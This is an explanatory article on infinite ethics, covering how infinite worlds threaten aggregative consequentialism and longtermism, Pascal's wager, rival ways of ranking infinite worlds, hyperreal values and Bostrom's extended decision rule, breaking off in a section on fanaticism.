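# Infinite ethics: infinite value and Pascal's wager in aggregative consequentialism and longtermism

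## How an infinite world makes every act seem indifferent

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely many people, and with choices that might bring about an infinite good or an infinite harm. It raises problems mainly for aggregative consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong by their effect on total value, where the total is the sum of the values of the world's parts. Utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, is the best-known example. Philosophers use the term value location for whatever carries value in the sum, such as a person, a moment of a life, or a region of space and time. In an infinite world the sum may be infinite, and then nothing we do seems to change it, because adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite total the same. No act is then better than any other, a result that the philosopher Nick Bostrom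 (2011) named infinitarian paralysis in *Infinite Ethics*.

This problem matters particularly to longtermists, who hold that the value of what we can do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. As Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, the most direct argument for this view relies on adding up value. Civilisation could last for millions or billions of years and everyone in it counts equally, so even a slight change in the chance of a good future can outweigh anything we do for the present. This argument fails if value can't be added up in this way.

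### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, and so beats the certain rescue of 50. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in notes that his friends published in 1670 after his death, applied this kind of reasoning to belief in God. In its modern form the wager looks like this, with a, b and c standing for any finite values:

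| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | a | ∞ |
| Do not believe | b | c | finite |

Any p above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. Believing therefore has the higher expected value whether p is one half or one in a trillion, and whatever believers give up on Earth. Bostrom notes that the table assumes unbelievers have no chance of an infinite reward and belief has no chance of leading to an infinite loss.

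Most of this literature deals with the smallest kind of infinity, called countable infinity. A collection is countably infinite if one can number all its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Adding a member does not make such a collection bigger, because the new member can take number 1 while each existing member's number goes up by one. In cardinal arithmetic, the standard arithmetic for the sizes of collections, infinity plus one is infinity, and so is infinity plus a billion.

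### Is our world infinite?

Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount ε, it contains infinitely many locations worth ε or more and infinitely many worth −ε or less. The minimum size matters because infinitely many goods can have a finite total if they shrink fast enough. For example, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Bostrom thought it likely that we live in such a world. In the standard Big Bang model, space is infinite if its geometry is flat or open (negatively curved, like a saddle), provided that it also has the simplest overall shape. What we can observe is then a vanishing fraction of the whole. Infinite space with matter throughout contains infinitely many planets. If each has some chance of producing intelligent life, infinitely many people exist with probability one, and infinitely many of them are happy and infinitely many unhappy. (Strictly, the chances must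 be independent enough and must not dwindle towards zero from planet to planet, which is reasonable if conditions elsewhere resemble those here.)

Recent measurements fit a flat or slightly open universe. Cosmologists express curvature as a number, Ω_K, which is zero for flat space, positive for open and negative for closed. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a large survey of galaxies and quasars with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see, and finds a value of 0.0021 ± 0.0011, within about two standard deviations of flat. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), from the South Pole Telescope, uses a similar combination and finds a value 2.5 standard deviations from flat on the open side, though the microwave background alone is compatible with flatness. The preference for open space is mild and fairly new. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that the Planck satellite's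 2018 data, taken alone, had pointed to a closed universe.

However, curvature cannot settle whether space is infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call the idea that it could a long-standing misconception. A flat space can close on itself, so that a traveller who goes far enough in a straight line returns to the starting point. *Probing the Universe's Topology through a Quantum System?* (2025) lists eighteen possible shapes for flat space, ten of which have finite volume. If space closed on itself within a short enough distance, the microwave sky would contain pairs of circles with matching patterns. Searches have found none, which rules out loops through our position shorter than about 98.5% of the diameter of the sphere from which that light reaches us. But Copi and colleagues stress that existing searches exclude only some shapes, sizes and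 observer positions. Astronomers could still discover a loop, but failing to find one would never prove that space is infinite.

The world could also be infinite because of eternal inflation, the hypothesis that the universe's early burst of expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions. Janssen (2026) writes in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that the resulting multiverse can become arbitrarily large and old, but physicists still have no unambiguous way to draw predictions from it. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) describes concrete models of eternal inflation alongside an argument that quantum gravity forbids it. Physicists also disagree about how long the universe will last. In one model from *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), fitted to recent dark-energy data, the universe collapses in about 20 billion years. If space is already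 infinite, such a collapse would not make the number of people finite.

So we don't know whether the world is infinite, though a good deal of physics suggests it is. Nobody can reasonably put the probability at zero, which is enough for the argument that follows.

### The paralysis argument

Bostrom takes an aggregative theory apart into four rules. The value rule lists what has value and how much. The domain rule fixes which parts of the world count, by default all of them. The aggregation rule turns local values into a total, by default the ordinary cardinal sum. The selection rule picks out the right acts, by default those with the highest expected total. With these defaults in place, the argument needs four premises:

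1. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its locations.
2. The world is canonically infinite, so it holds an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad.
3. Whatever we do, we add or remove only a finite amount of either.
4. An infinite quantity stays the same when one adds or subtracts a finite quantity.

Someone who ends a famine therefore leaves the world with the same infinite amounts of good and bad as someone who starts one, so the selection rule gives no reason to prefer either act. Bostrom's own example is causing or preventing another holocaust, and he thinks this conclusion refutes any theory that implies it.

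If the world contains infinitely many ruined lives, preventing an atrocity does not change the total. This problem is different from the familiar thought that we are small. In a finite universe with a hundred thousand other inhabited planets, each with its own atrocities, preventing one on Earth would still reduce the total by millions of ruined lives, even though that would be a tiny share of the whole.

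Doubting the second premise does not solve the problem unless the probability of an infinite world is exactly zero. Suppose a woman gives an infinite world a probability of one in a thousand and is deciding whether to save a million lives. Let V be the good that exists anyway if the world is finite. If she acts, the expected amount of good is 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × (V + 1,000,000). If she does not, it is 0.001 × ∞ + 0.999 × V. Both are infinite. The same goes for the expected amount of bad, so a small probability of an infinite world causes the same problem as certainty. Bostrom therefore holds that the standard theory fails even an undemanding test, because it goes wrong in situations we actually face and not only in far-fetched ones.

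There is a further difficulty, which is that a canonically infinite world may have no total at all. Take a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1, and add them up in three ways:

- (2 − 1) + (2 − 1) + (2 − 1) + … Each bracket is worth 1, and the sum grows without limit.
- (2 − 1 − 1) + (2 − 1 − 1) + … The running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never settles.
- (2 − 1 − 1 − 1) + (2 − 1 − 1 − 1) + … Each bracket is worth −1, and the sum falls without limit.

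All three sums count every person exactly once. The third takes three −1s for every +2, but it leaves nobody out because there are infinitely many of each. People do not come in a natural order, so their welfare gives us no reason to prefer one sum over the others. Strictly speaking, then, the problem in a canonically infinite world is that the net totals do not exist, so acts cannot tie on them.

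### Which theories are affected

Changing the value rule does not help, because an infinite world of the kind cosmologists describe contains infinitely many good and bad things whether one counts pleasure, satisfied preferences, virtue or beauty. Average utilitarianism has the same problem as the total version, since a benefit of ten units adds less to the average as the population grows, and nothing if the population is infinite. Bostrom argues that the problem also affects prioritarian views, which give extra weight to the worst off, and G. E. Moore's view that value can belong to whole societies or other "organic unities", since there may be infinitely many of those too.

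Many people who would not call themselves consequentialists hold a mixed theory, on which we should keep our promises and respect rights but also, within those limits, do what good we can. In an infinite world, the duty to do good no longer favours any act over another. The rest of the theory may still forbid murder, but it doesn't explain why one should give to a famine appeal. A theory could avoid this problem entirely only by recognising no moral reason to make the world better, which most people would find hard to accept.

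Pascal's wager uses the same arithmetic, but Bostrom argues that one good answer to it does not work for aggregationism. A prudent person can deny that she values heaven infinitely. If what she has reason to do depends on her preferences, and she would not give up everything on Earth for a one-in-a-trillion chance of paradise, then her preference for paradise is finite and the ∞ in the table is a mistake. An aggregationist cannot reply this way, because her theory fixes the value of a world by adding up the value of its parts. If infinitely many parts are each worth more than some fixed positive amount, the world contains infinite value whatever she prefers, and she cannot deny this without giving up the theory. Bostrom concedes in a note that the contrast is weaker for anyone who thinks prudence depends on something other than preference.

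### Counting the difference instead of the total

The obvious reply is that we should judge an act by the difference it makes, not by the total value of the world. A doctor who saves a patient has done some good, however many other patients there are in the universe. Bostrom considers a version of this reply, which he calls the causal approach. It changes the domain rule so that we evaluate only the changes our acts cause. Suppose there is an endless line of people, alternately at +1 and −1, and you can raise one person from +1 to +2. The total is undefined before and after, but the change is +1, so on this approach you should do it.

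The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument on the totalist's behalf, saying that we can judge an act by how much value it adds, regardless of how much the world already contains. In a world of infinitely many people at a welfare level of 1, raising ten of them to 2 adds ten units of welfare, and that is worth doing. For this reason, he regards paralysis as the lesser part of the problem with infinities.

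Bostrom sees a cost. On the causal approach you ought to help the person in the line even though, by the theory's own account of value, helping does not make the world better. That is an odd thing for a consequentialist to say. One can remove the oddity by letting differences decide which world is better in the first place. Tarsney and Wilkinson state the principle, which they call Sum of Differences, as follows. Let V₁(l) be the value at location l in outcome O₁, and V₂(l) the value at the same location in O₂, counting a location that does not exist as zero. Then O₁ is better than O₂ if

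Σ (V₁(l) − V₂(l)) > 0,

where the sum runs over all locations and has to come out the same in whatever order one adds. It may be a positive number or positive infinity. If it is zero, the outcomes are equally good. Their illustration is this:

| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| O₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| O₁ − O₂ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

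Both rows of values add up to infinity, but the differences between them add up to 1, so O₁ is better. When two outcomes differ at only finitely many locations, the principle gives the same answer as ordinary addition at those locations. Nearly every proposal for ranking infinite worlds implies this principle, and the few exceptions that Tarsney and Wilkinson know of also violate the Pareto principle. The Pareto principle says that a change that is better for some and worse for none is an improvement.

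This is a good answer to paralysis if our acts have only finite effects, and physics gives some reason to think they do. The effects of our acts can't travel faster than light, and the universe appears to be heading for a "heat death" in which life as we know it is impossible. If so, we can affect only finitely many lives. The expansion of space narrows our reach further, since distant galaxies are expected to pass beyond a horizon, which should settle at a constant distance according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

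But current physics could be wrong, and a reasonable person gives some probability to theories on which we can affect infinitely many locations. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to run infinitely many computations in a finite time. Bostrom adds that even if nothing can travel faster than light, an endlessly cyclic universe could let us affect infinitely many lives. He argues that if such possibilities have any probability, the expected value of the changes we cause is undefined, and paralysis returns. We could stipulate that only effects within reach of light count, but it would plainly be wrong to ignore people beyond that limit if we came to think it quite likely that we could help them.

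A second route to infinite effects requires no new physics if we adopt a different theory of choice, evidential decision theory. Under this theory, an act's value depends partly on what the act is evidence for. If infinitely many people elsewhere are just like you and face the same decision, your giving to charity is evidence that they all give. Your options then differ at infinitely many locations, even though you cause only the local difference.

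Sum of Differences can rank some acts even when the difference between them is infinite. Suppose one act would give everyone in an infinite population one extra unit of value, and another would give everyone two. Both acts add infinite value, so comparing the totals they add ranks neither above the other. Sum of Differences instead compares the acts at each location. The second act is ahead by 1 at every location, so the differences sum to positive infinity in any order, and the second act is better. But most real choices help some people at the expense of others. Suppose one act would leave infinitely many people two units better off than its alternative would, and infinitely many others one unit worse off. The differences are then infinitely many +2s and −1s, and their sum again depends on the order in which one adds them.

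## Why infinite worlds are hard to rank

### People or times

To compare two worlds location by location, we first have to decide whether the locations are, for example, people or days. In a finite world the choice doesn't affect the total, because adding up welfare by person or by day gives the same sum. But in 1995 James Cain showed that in an infinite world the two methods can lead to opposite rankings.

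Carlsmith gives a simple version of Cain's case. In a world he calls the zone of suffering, an endless line of immortal people all start happy, at +1 per day. On day 1 the first person drops permanently to −1, on day 2 the second person does the same, and so on. In the zone of happiness, everyone starts at −1 and each day one more person rises permanently to +1. On any given day in the zone of suffering, only finitely many people are unhappy and infinitely many are happy, so it is the better world when the two are compared day by day. But it is worse when they are compared person by person, because everyone in it has only finitely many happy days, followed by an eternity of misery.

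The conflict does not depend on immortality. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, describes a choice between two plans for the same infinite population, whose members start as frozen embryos and so can be born at any time. Under plan A, each generation has three people with a welfare of 1. Under plan B, each generation has one person, who has more resources and a welfare of 2. Plan A produces 3 units of welfare per generation and plan B produces 2, but every person is better off under plan B.

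When ranking worlds by people conflicts with ranking them by points in space and time, many philosophers rank by people. Carlsmith prefers the zone of happiness because he would rather live there, and Askell argues that ethics is about how people fare, not how welfare is distributed across space and time. Suppose, then, that people are the locations of value.

### Pareto against full anonymity

The Pareto principle looks very hard to deny. So does full anonymity, the principle that two worlds are equally good if we can pair off their people one to one at equal welfare. It expresses the utilitarian idea that it doesn't matter who enjoys a given benefit. The two principles never conflict in finite worlds, but Luc Van Liedekerke showed in 1995 that they do in infinite ones. Suppose two worlds contain the same infinite sequence of people. In the first, every fourth person has welfare 1 and the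 rest have 0. In the second, every second person has welfare 1, including everyone who has it in the first. The Pareto principle implies that the second world is better, because some people are better off in it and no one is worse off. Full anonymity implies that the worlds are equally good, because each has infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can pair them off at equal welfare.

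| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Second world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

The second world is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it is better. But we can also pair everyone in the first world with someone in the second:

- Among the happy, pair 1 with 1, 5 with 3, 9 with 5, and in general 4k + 1 with 2k + 1.
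- Among those at 0, pair 2 with 2, 3 with 4, 4 with 6, 6 with 8, 7 with 10, and in general the nth such person in the first world with person 2n in the second.

This pairing includes everyone in both worlds, and the two people in each pair have the same welfare. Full anonymity therefore implies that the worlds are equally good, which contradicts Pareto.

Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero describe a world with one person for every integer, positive and negative, where person i has welfare i. If everyone's welfare rises by 1, each integer is still the welfare level of exactly one person, so full anonymity implies that the change did no good, even though everyone gained.

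Most writers respond by replacing full anonymity with finite anonymity, which allows us to exchange the welfare levels of only finitely many people. Finite anonymity cannot conflict with Pareto, because if such an exchange leaves one person worse off, it must leave another better off. Full anonymity also has the unattractive implication that if infinitely many people are already miserable, creating infinitely many more at the same level makes the world no worse.

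The alternative is to weaken Pareto. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) use a principle that guarantees an improvement only when a change makes nobody worse off and all but finitely many people better off. They prove that a numerical ranking can combine this principle with full anonymity exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no set ordered like the integers, which continue endlessly both up and down. That condition excludes the case of Hamkins and Montero. However, the ranking they construct ignores many differences between worlds. If the possible levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the world with fewer people at level 1 is better, and two worlds are equally good if both have infinitely many people at level 1. If everyone were at level 1, raising every second person to level 100 would therefore not count as an improvement.

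### Askell's four axioms

Even with full anonymity out of the way, Pareto ranks very few worlds, since almost any real choice is worse for somebody. Askell shows that it is surprisingly difficult to go further. The argument uses four axioms:

1. Pareto.
2. Transitivity: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
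3. Qualitativeness: whether one world is at least as good as another depends on what the two worlds are like and how they are related, not on which particular individuals live in them.
4. The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds and any way of exchanging the people in them, there is another pair exactly like it except for who plays which part.

Suppose two worlds, Clement and Stormy, each consist of infinitely many islands, with four people on each island. On every island in Clement, three people are happy and one is miserable, while on every island in Stormy, one is happy and three are miserable. No one exists in both worlds. Nearly everyone would say that Clement is better.

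To see the problem, divide Clement's people into three infinite groups, A, B and C, and Stormy's into D, E and F. Then build a duplicate of each world using the other world's people:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | miserable | miserable | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | miserable |
| Duplicate Clement | – | – | – | happy | miserable | miserable |
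| Duplicate Stormy | happy | happy | miserable | – | – | – |

Duplicate Clement still has three happy people on every island, although they all come from group D. This is possible because D is infinite and can fill as many places as we like.

Suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement by Pareto, because group E is happier in Stormy and nobody is worse off. Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy, because this pair is just like the original one. Duplicate Stormy is better than Clement by Pareto, because group B is happier in Duplicate Stormy and nobody is worse off. By transitivity, Clement is better than itself, which is impossible. So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy. If we divide the people differently, the same reasoning shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement. The two worlds are therefore incomparable,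 meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Askell extends this result to worlds that share some or all of their people, and concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable. Adding facts, such as where the islands are or how rich each person's life is, doesn't make them comparable, because the duplicates share all those facts.

The Permutation Principle is perhaps the easiest axiom to doubt. If Bill Clinton could not have existed without being his father's son, then he and his father could not swap roles in any possible world. Askell replies that the duplicates only have to be logically possible. Otherwise the argument might not apply to a pair of worlds merely because their inhabitants are related, and it is hard to see why family relationships should make two worlds comparable.

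### Permutation invariance

We can reach the same conclusion more quickly if the same people exist in every world. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) replaces full anonymity with a weaker kind of impartiality. Full anonymity implies that reshuffling welfare within a world leaves it just as good. Permutation invariance requires only that reshuffling two worlds in the same way preserves their ranking. This is compatible with Pareto, because if one world is better than another for some people and worse for none, that remains true after we reshuffle both in the same way.

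But together with Pareto it rules out a complete ranking. Let Odd be the world where the odd-numbered people are at 1 and everyone else is at 0, and let Even be the reverse. Swapping person 1 with person 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns each world into the other. If Odd were better than Even, Even would also be better than Odd, so neither is better. They can't be equally good either. Let Odd-minus be the same as Odd except that person 1 is at 0. Odd is better than Odd-minus by Pareto, so if Odd and Even were equally good, Even would be better than Odd-minus. But swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on turns Even and Odd-minus into each other, so Odd-minus would also be better than Even, which is impossible. Odd and Even are therefore incomparable.

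For worlds in which welfare takes only finitely many values, Goodman and Lederman prove that Sum of Differences makes every comparison that any ranking can make while satisfying Pareto, permutation invariance and one further axiom. The further axiom is that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when we average each of them, person by person, with the same third world. Egalitarians will reject that axiom, but those who accept all three cannot find a ranking of these worlds with fewer gaps.

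### Can we live with incomparability?

One objection is that people who accept incomparability can be led to throw away money. Carlsmith uses Hamkins and Montero's world, which has one person at each integer welfare level. Call this world Low, and call the same world with everyone one unit better off High. A third world, Other, contains entirely different people, again one at each integer level. Other looks just as good as Low and just as good as High, but it cannot be equal to both because High is better than Low. The usual answer is that Other is incomparable with each of them.

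Suppose God is about to create Low, and he pays a dollar to create High instead, which is better. Other is incomparable to both, so he may accept an offer to swap High for Other, and then another to swap Other for Low. He ends up with the world he started with and one dollar less. A defender of incomparability can tell him to refuse the last trade because he has already given up something better than Low. But then he treats Other as if it were better than Low merely because of the trades he happened to make, which Carlsmith finds arbitrary.

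Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, give an argument that involves only a single choice. They mainly discuss ordinary lives, such as an artist's and a banker's, but they note that it applies to infinite populations too. Take two infinite groups, S and T, and number the members of each. We choose between two lotteries on one fair coin. The table shows which members of each group end up happy:

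| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group S | odd | even | odd, with a small bonus for one person | even |
| Group T | even | odd | odd | even |

In both lotteries everyone has a 50% chance of being happy, and the only difference in anyone's prospects is that Lottery 2 gives one person a chance of a bonus. Lottery 2 therefore seems better by the principle of Personal Good, under which a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. But if happiness for the odd-numbered people and happiness for the even-numbered people are incomparable, then both outcomes of Lottery 2 are incomparable with both outcomes of Lottery 1. A second principle, Negative Dominance, then implies that Lottery 2 is not better, because a lottery cannot be better than another if none of its outcomes is at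 least as good as any outcome of the other. We have to give up Personal Good, Negative Dominance or the claim of incomparability.

Tarsney and colleagues offer defenders of incomparability a good reply. When populations can be infinite or unboundedly large, the two principles conflict even if every outcome is comparable. They describe a lottery in which everyone who might exist has, if they exist, a two-thirds chance of a life at +1 and a one-third chance of a life at −1, yet total welfare is certain to be −1. The number of people at risk roughly doubles at each stage, so the unlucky always outnumber the lucky by one. Reversing the signs gives a lottery that is worse for each person but certain to have a total of +1. One of the principles must therefore fail in such cases anyway, so having to give it up here is a weaker objection to incomparability.

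Negative Dominance is the more natural principle to drop. If incomparability means that several complete rankings are acceptable, then Lottery 2 has a winning outcome on each of them. Heads wins if odd is at least as good as even, and tails wins if even is better, but we can't say which. The three co-authors draw different conclusions. Spears thinks the argument counts against incomparability, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good.

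### Ranking by time and place

These replies make incomparability easier to defend in theory, but we would still be unable to rank the options in some very ordinary choices. In *Infinite Utility*, Jonsson (2021) describes a society that can either conserve a natural resource or deplete it. Assume that one person lives in each eighty-year period, forever. Conservation gives welfare levels of 2, 2, 2, 2, …, and depletion gives 3, 3, 1, 1, …. Policies affect who is born, so the two futures contain different people. If people are the locations, we must compare infinitely many lives at 2 with infinitely many other lives at 1, and Sum of Differences gives no answer.

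Jonsson proposes treating "people at times" as the locations, such as whoever turns out to be born in the third period. Conservation is then worse by 1 for the first two locations and better by 1 for all the others, so it is the better policy. But this view sometimes conflicts with Pareto for actual people.

Expansionism extends the idea to space as well as time. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed it in 1997, and Frank Arntzenius and Hayden Wilkinson have since defended versions of it. We start from some point, let a region grow outwards at a uniform rate, and compare the value inside it in the two worlds. One world is better if, for every such expansion, its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. (Vallentyne and Kagan also require the lead to stay above some fixed positive amount.) With happy people at +1 and miserable people at −1, Clement and Stormy compare like this:

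| Islands in the region | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | 2 | 20 | 2,000 | 2k |
| Stormy | −2 | −20 | −2,000 | −2k |
| Clement's lead | 4 | 40 | 4,000 | 4k |

Clement is ahead wherever we start, so it is better, as we wanted to say. Arntzenius extends the method to uncertain choices by using the expected value at each location. For example, a coin toss that gives every location either 4 or 0 has an expected value of 2 at every location, so it is better than a certain 1 everywhere.

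Expansionism leaves Cain's two worlds unranked. A region that spreads through space faster than the zone of suffering contains mostly people whom the zone has not yet reached, while a slower one contains mostly people inside the zone, so different expansions favour different worlds. We also cannot apply the method when two worlds have no regions in common, as when one lasts forever in a small space and the other fills infinite space for a day.

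A more serious problem is that, under expansionism, packing the same value more densely makes a world better. Imagine an endless line of happy planets, each worth 1 and spaced 10 units apart, that never have contact with one another. If we move them to 9 units apart, a stretch of length L contains about L/9 of them instead of L/10, a gain of L/90, which grows without limit as L increases. Suppose that moving the planets also creates a hell worth −1,000,000. The gain outweighs the hell in any region longer than about 90 million units, so under expansionism the move makes the world better, even though it benefits nobody and the people in hell suffer.

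Expansionism can also favour a world that is worse for infinitely many people and better for none. Askell describes two island worlds, Balmy and Blustery, that contain the same three infinite groups of people:

| | X | Y | Z | On each island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balmy | happy | miserable | miserable | 3 happy, 1 miserable |
| Blustery | happy | happy | miserable | 1 happy, 3 miserable |

In Balmy, people from X take three places on every island, and people from Y and Z take turns in the fourth. In Blustery, people from Z take three places, and people from X and Y take turns in the fourth. Expansionism implies that Balmy is better, even though everyone in Y would be happier in Blustery and no one would be less happy.

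Askell regards this as a convincing refutation. Arntzenius was aware of the conflict with Pareto, but he has no strong view about which principle should take priority and doubts that we will ever face a choice where it matters. Restricting expansionism to worlds that Pareto cannot rank directly does not avoid the conflict. Clement and Stormy are such worlds, and Askell's argument shows that ranking even this pair conflicts with Pareto, given the other three axioms.

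### Hyperreal values

So far we have only tried to say which of two worlds is better. To calculate expected values we also need to know how good each one is. Bostrom suggested using hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with many different infinite and infinitely small ones. A sequence of real numbers represents each hyperreal, so we can represent a world's value by its running totals:

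- The world 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which represent an infinite number called ω.
- The world 3, 1, 1, … has running totals 3, 4, 5, …, which represent ω + 2.

Adding two units of welfare therefore changes even an infinite total by exactly 2. Ord suggested this approach to Bostrom in 2004, and his *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops it into a general theory of infinite sums and integrals. In this theory, the world 2, 2, 2, … is worth 2ω, exactly twice as much as 1, 1, 1, ….

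Hyperreal numbers let us compare gambles that standard arithmetic cannot tell apart. Suppose one act has a 60% chance of producing the world 1, 1, 1, … and another has a 40% chance of producing 2, 2, 2, …. Each produces nothing if it fails. In standard arithmetic, both acts have an expected value of ∞. With hyperreals, the first is worth 0.6 × ω = 0.6ω and the second 0.4 × 2ω = 0.8ω, so the second is better.

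Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and the difficulty is deciding which sets are large. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. When a set and its complement are both infinite, we have to choose which of the two is large, and our choices must be consistent with each other. A full set of choices is called a free ultrafilter. There are infinitely many free ultrafilters, and there is no ethical reason to prefer one over another.

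The choice of which sets of positions count as large can change the ranking. The world 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, … has running totals 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …. Exactly one of three sets of positions can be large: 1, 4, 7, …; 2, 5, 8, …; or 3, 6, 9, …. If the first set is large, the world is worth 1 and is better than an empty world. If the second is large, it is worth −1 and is worse than an empty world. If the third is large, it is worth 0 and is just as good as an empty world.

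Ord responds by treating a claim as determinately true only if it holds for every ultrafilter. It is then determinate that this world is worth 1, −1 or 0, but indeterminate whether it is better than nothing. Changes are usually easier to evaluate than totals. For example, adding 7 to any one person's welfare raises the value by exactly 7, whichever ultrafilter we use. Ord also considers averaging over ultrafilters, but has not found a satisfactory way to do it.

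If we instead pick a single ultrafilter, we get a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers independently proved that no one can explicitly describe any complete ranking of infinite streams of welfare that satisfies both principles. We can prove that such rankings exist only by assuming something like the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

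When Ord's approach gives a determinate ranking of two streams of welfare over time, an older rule from economics, the overtaking criterion, already gives the same ranking. Under this rule, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Ord's hyperreals also measure the size of the difference.

They also depend on order, as the older rule does. If we delay the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one period and put a zero first, its value falls by ω, although we have only moved everything later. Ord accepts this because we would get the same new stream, 0, 1, 2, …, by taking one unit away from every period, which Pareto requires us to count as a loss. People have no natural order, and he does not see how to apply the method to them directly. For welfare spread through space, he adds up the value inside a growing cube or sphere, much as expansionists do. He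 has to choose a centre to get a definite total, and as far as we know the universe doesn't have one.

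## When any chance of infinite value outweighs everything finite

Using hyperreal numbers changes how we add up value. Bostrom also considers keeping the standard arithmetic and instead changing the selection rule, which determines which acts are right.

### The extended decision rule

Bostrom's extended decision rule (EDR) uses two probabilities. P(∞⁺ | A) is the probability, if we do act A, of a world with infinite good and at most finite bad. P(∞⁻ | A) is the probability of a world with infinite bad and at most finite good. We then choose in two steps:

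1. Find the acts for which P(∞⁺ | A) − P(∞⁻ | A) is greatest. If there is only one, do it.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value given that the world is finite.

A canonically infinite world contains both infinite good and infinite bad, so it counts towards neither probability, which is how the rule avoids paralysis. Suppose a woman is 99.9% sure that the world is canonically infinite and thinks that otherwise it is finite. She can feed a starving village or burn it down. Both acts score 0 − 0 = 0 at the first step, so she moves to the second. Feeding the village is better in a finite world, so she should feed it. It doesn't matter that she thinks a finite world is improbable, because she loses nothing by acting as if the world were finite when it is infinite.

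Bostrom finds this justification fragile because it makes the wrongness of genocide depend on some chance that the universe is finite or that our acts affect the probability of infinite value. If the woman became certain that the world was canonically infinite, the rule would give her no reason not to burn the village.

### Paying any finite price

The more serious problem is that the first step has absolute priority over the second. Suppose we must choose between two acts:

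| Act | Probability of infinite good | Probability of infinite bad | Difference | Lives saved if the world is finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 10 billion |
| Gamble | 0.010000000001 | 0.002 | 0.008000000001 | 0 |

Under the extended decision rule (EDR), we should gamble and let ten billion people die, because gambling raises the probability of infinite good by one in a trillion. That difference settles the choice, so we never compare the finite values in the last column. In Bostrom's example, raising the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% justifies an act that is certain to destroy a million human species.

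Carlsmith imagines a finite world in which everyone is miserable. A blue button is certain to turn it into a vast utopia that lasts for trillions of years. A red button has a one in Graham's number chance of creating a utopia that lasts forever. (Graham's number is so large that its digits would not fit in the observable universe.) Under the EDR, we should press red. We should still press it if we find that we overestimated its chance of working by another factor of Graham's number, or that it also tortures a zillion kittens. We should press it even if the prize is only a single barely conscious, slightly happy lizard floating in space forever, because the lizard's happiness still adds up to infinity.

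Bostrom called this fanaticism, but philosophers now often use the word for a claim about finite goods. The two claims are:

- **Infinite fanaticism:** any positive probability of an infinite good is better than any finite good for certain.
- **Finite fanaticism:** for any finite good x and any positive probability p, there is some finite good y such that a probability p of y is better than x for certain.

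Finite fanatics still consider probabilities and what they would give up. If they maximise expected value, they will give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion, but not for the same chance of saving half a trillion. In "Pascal's Mugging", Bostrom describes an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal an enormous finite reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

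We can often reject a gamble on a finite reward because the chance of success is too small for the size of the reward, but to reject a gamble on an infinite reward for that reason, we would have to show that the chance is smaller than any positive number. Bostrom doubts that anyone could justify such confidence.

### Worlds that mix infinite good and infinite bad

The lizard's world counts as infinitely good because it contains no suffering. Carlsmith describes two worlds that the EDR treats very differently. In Heaven + Speck, infinitely many people live in bliss forever, except that each once gets a speck in their eye. In Hell + Lollypop, infinitely many people are tortured forever, except that each once gets to lick a lollypop.

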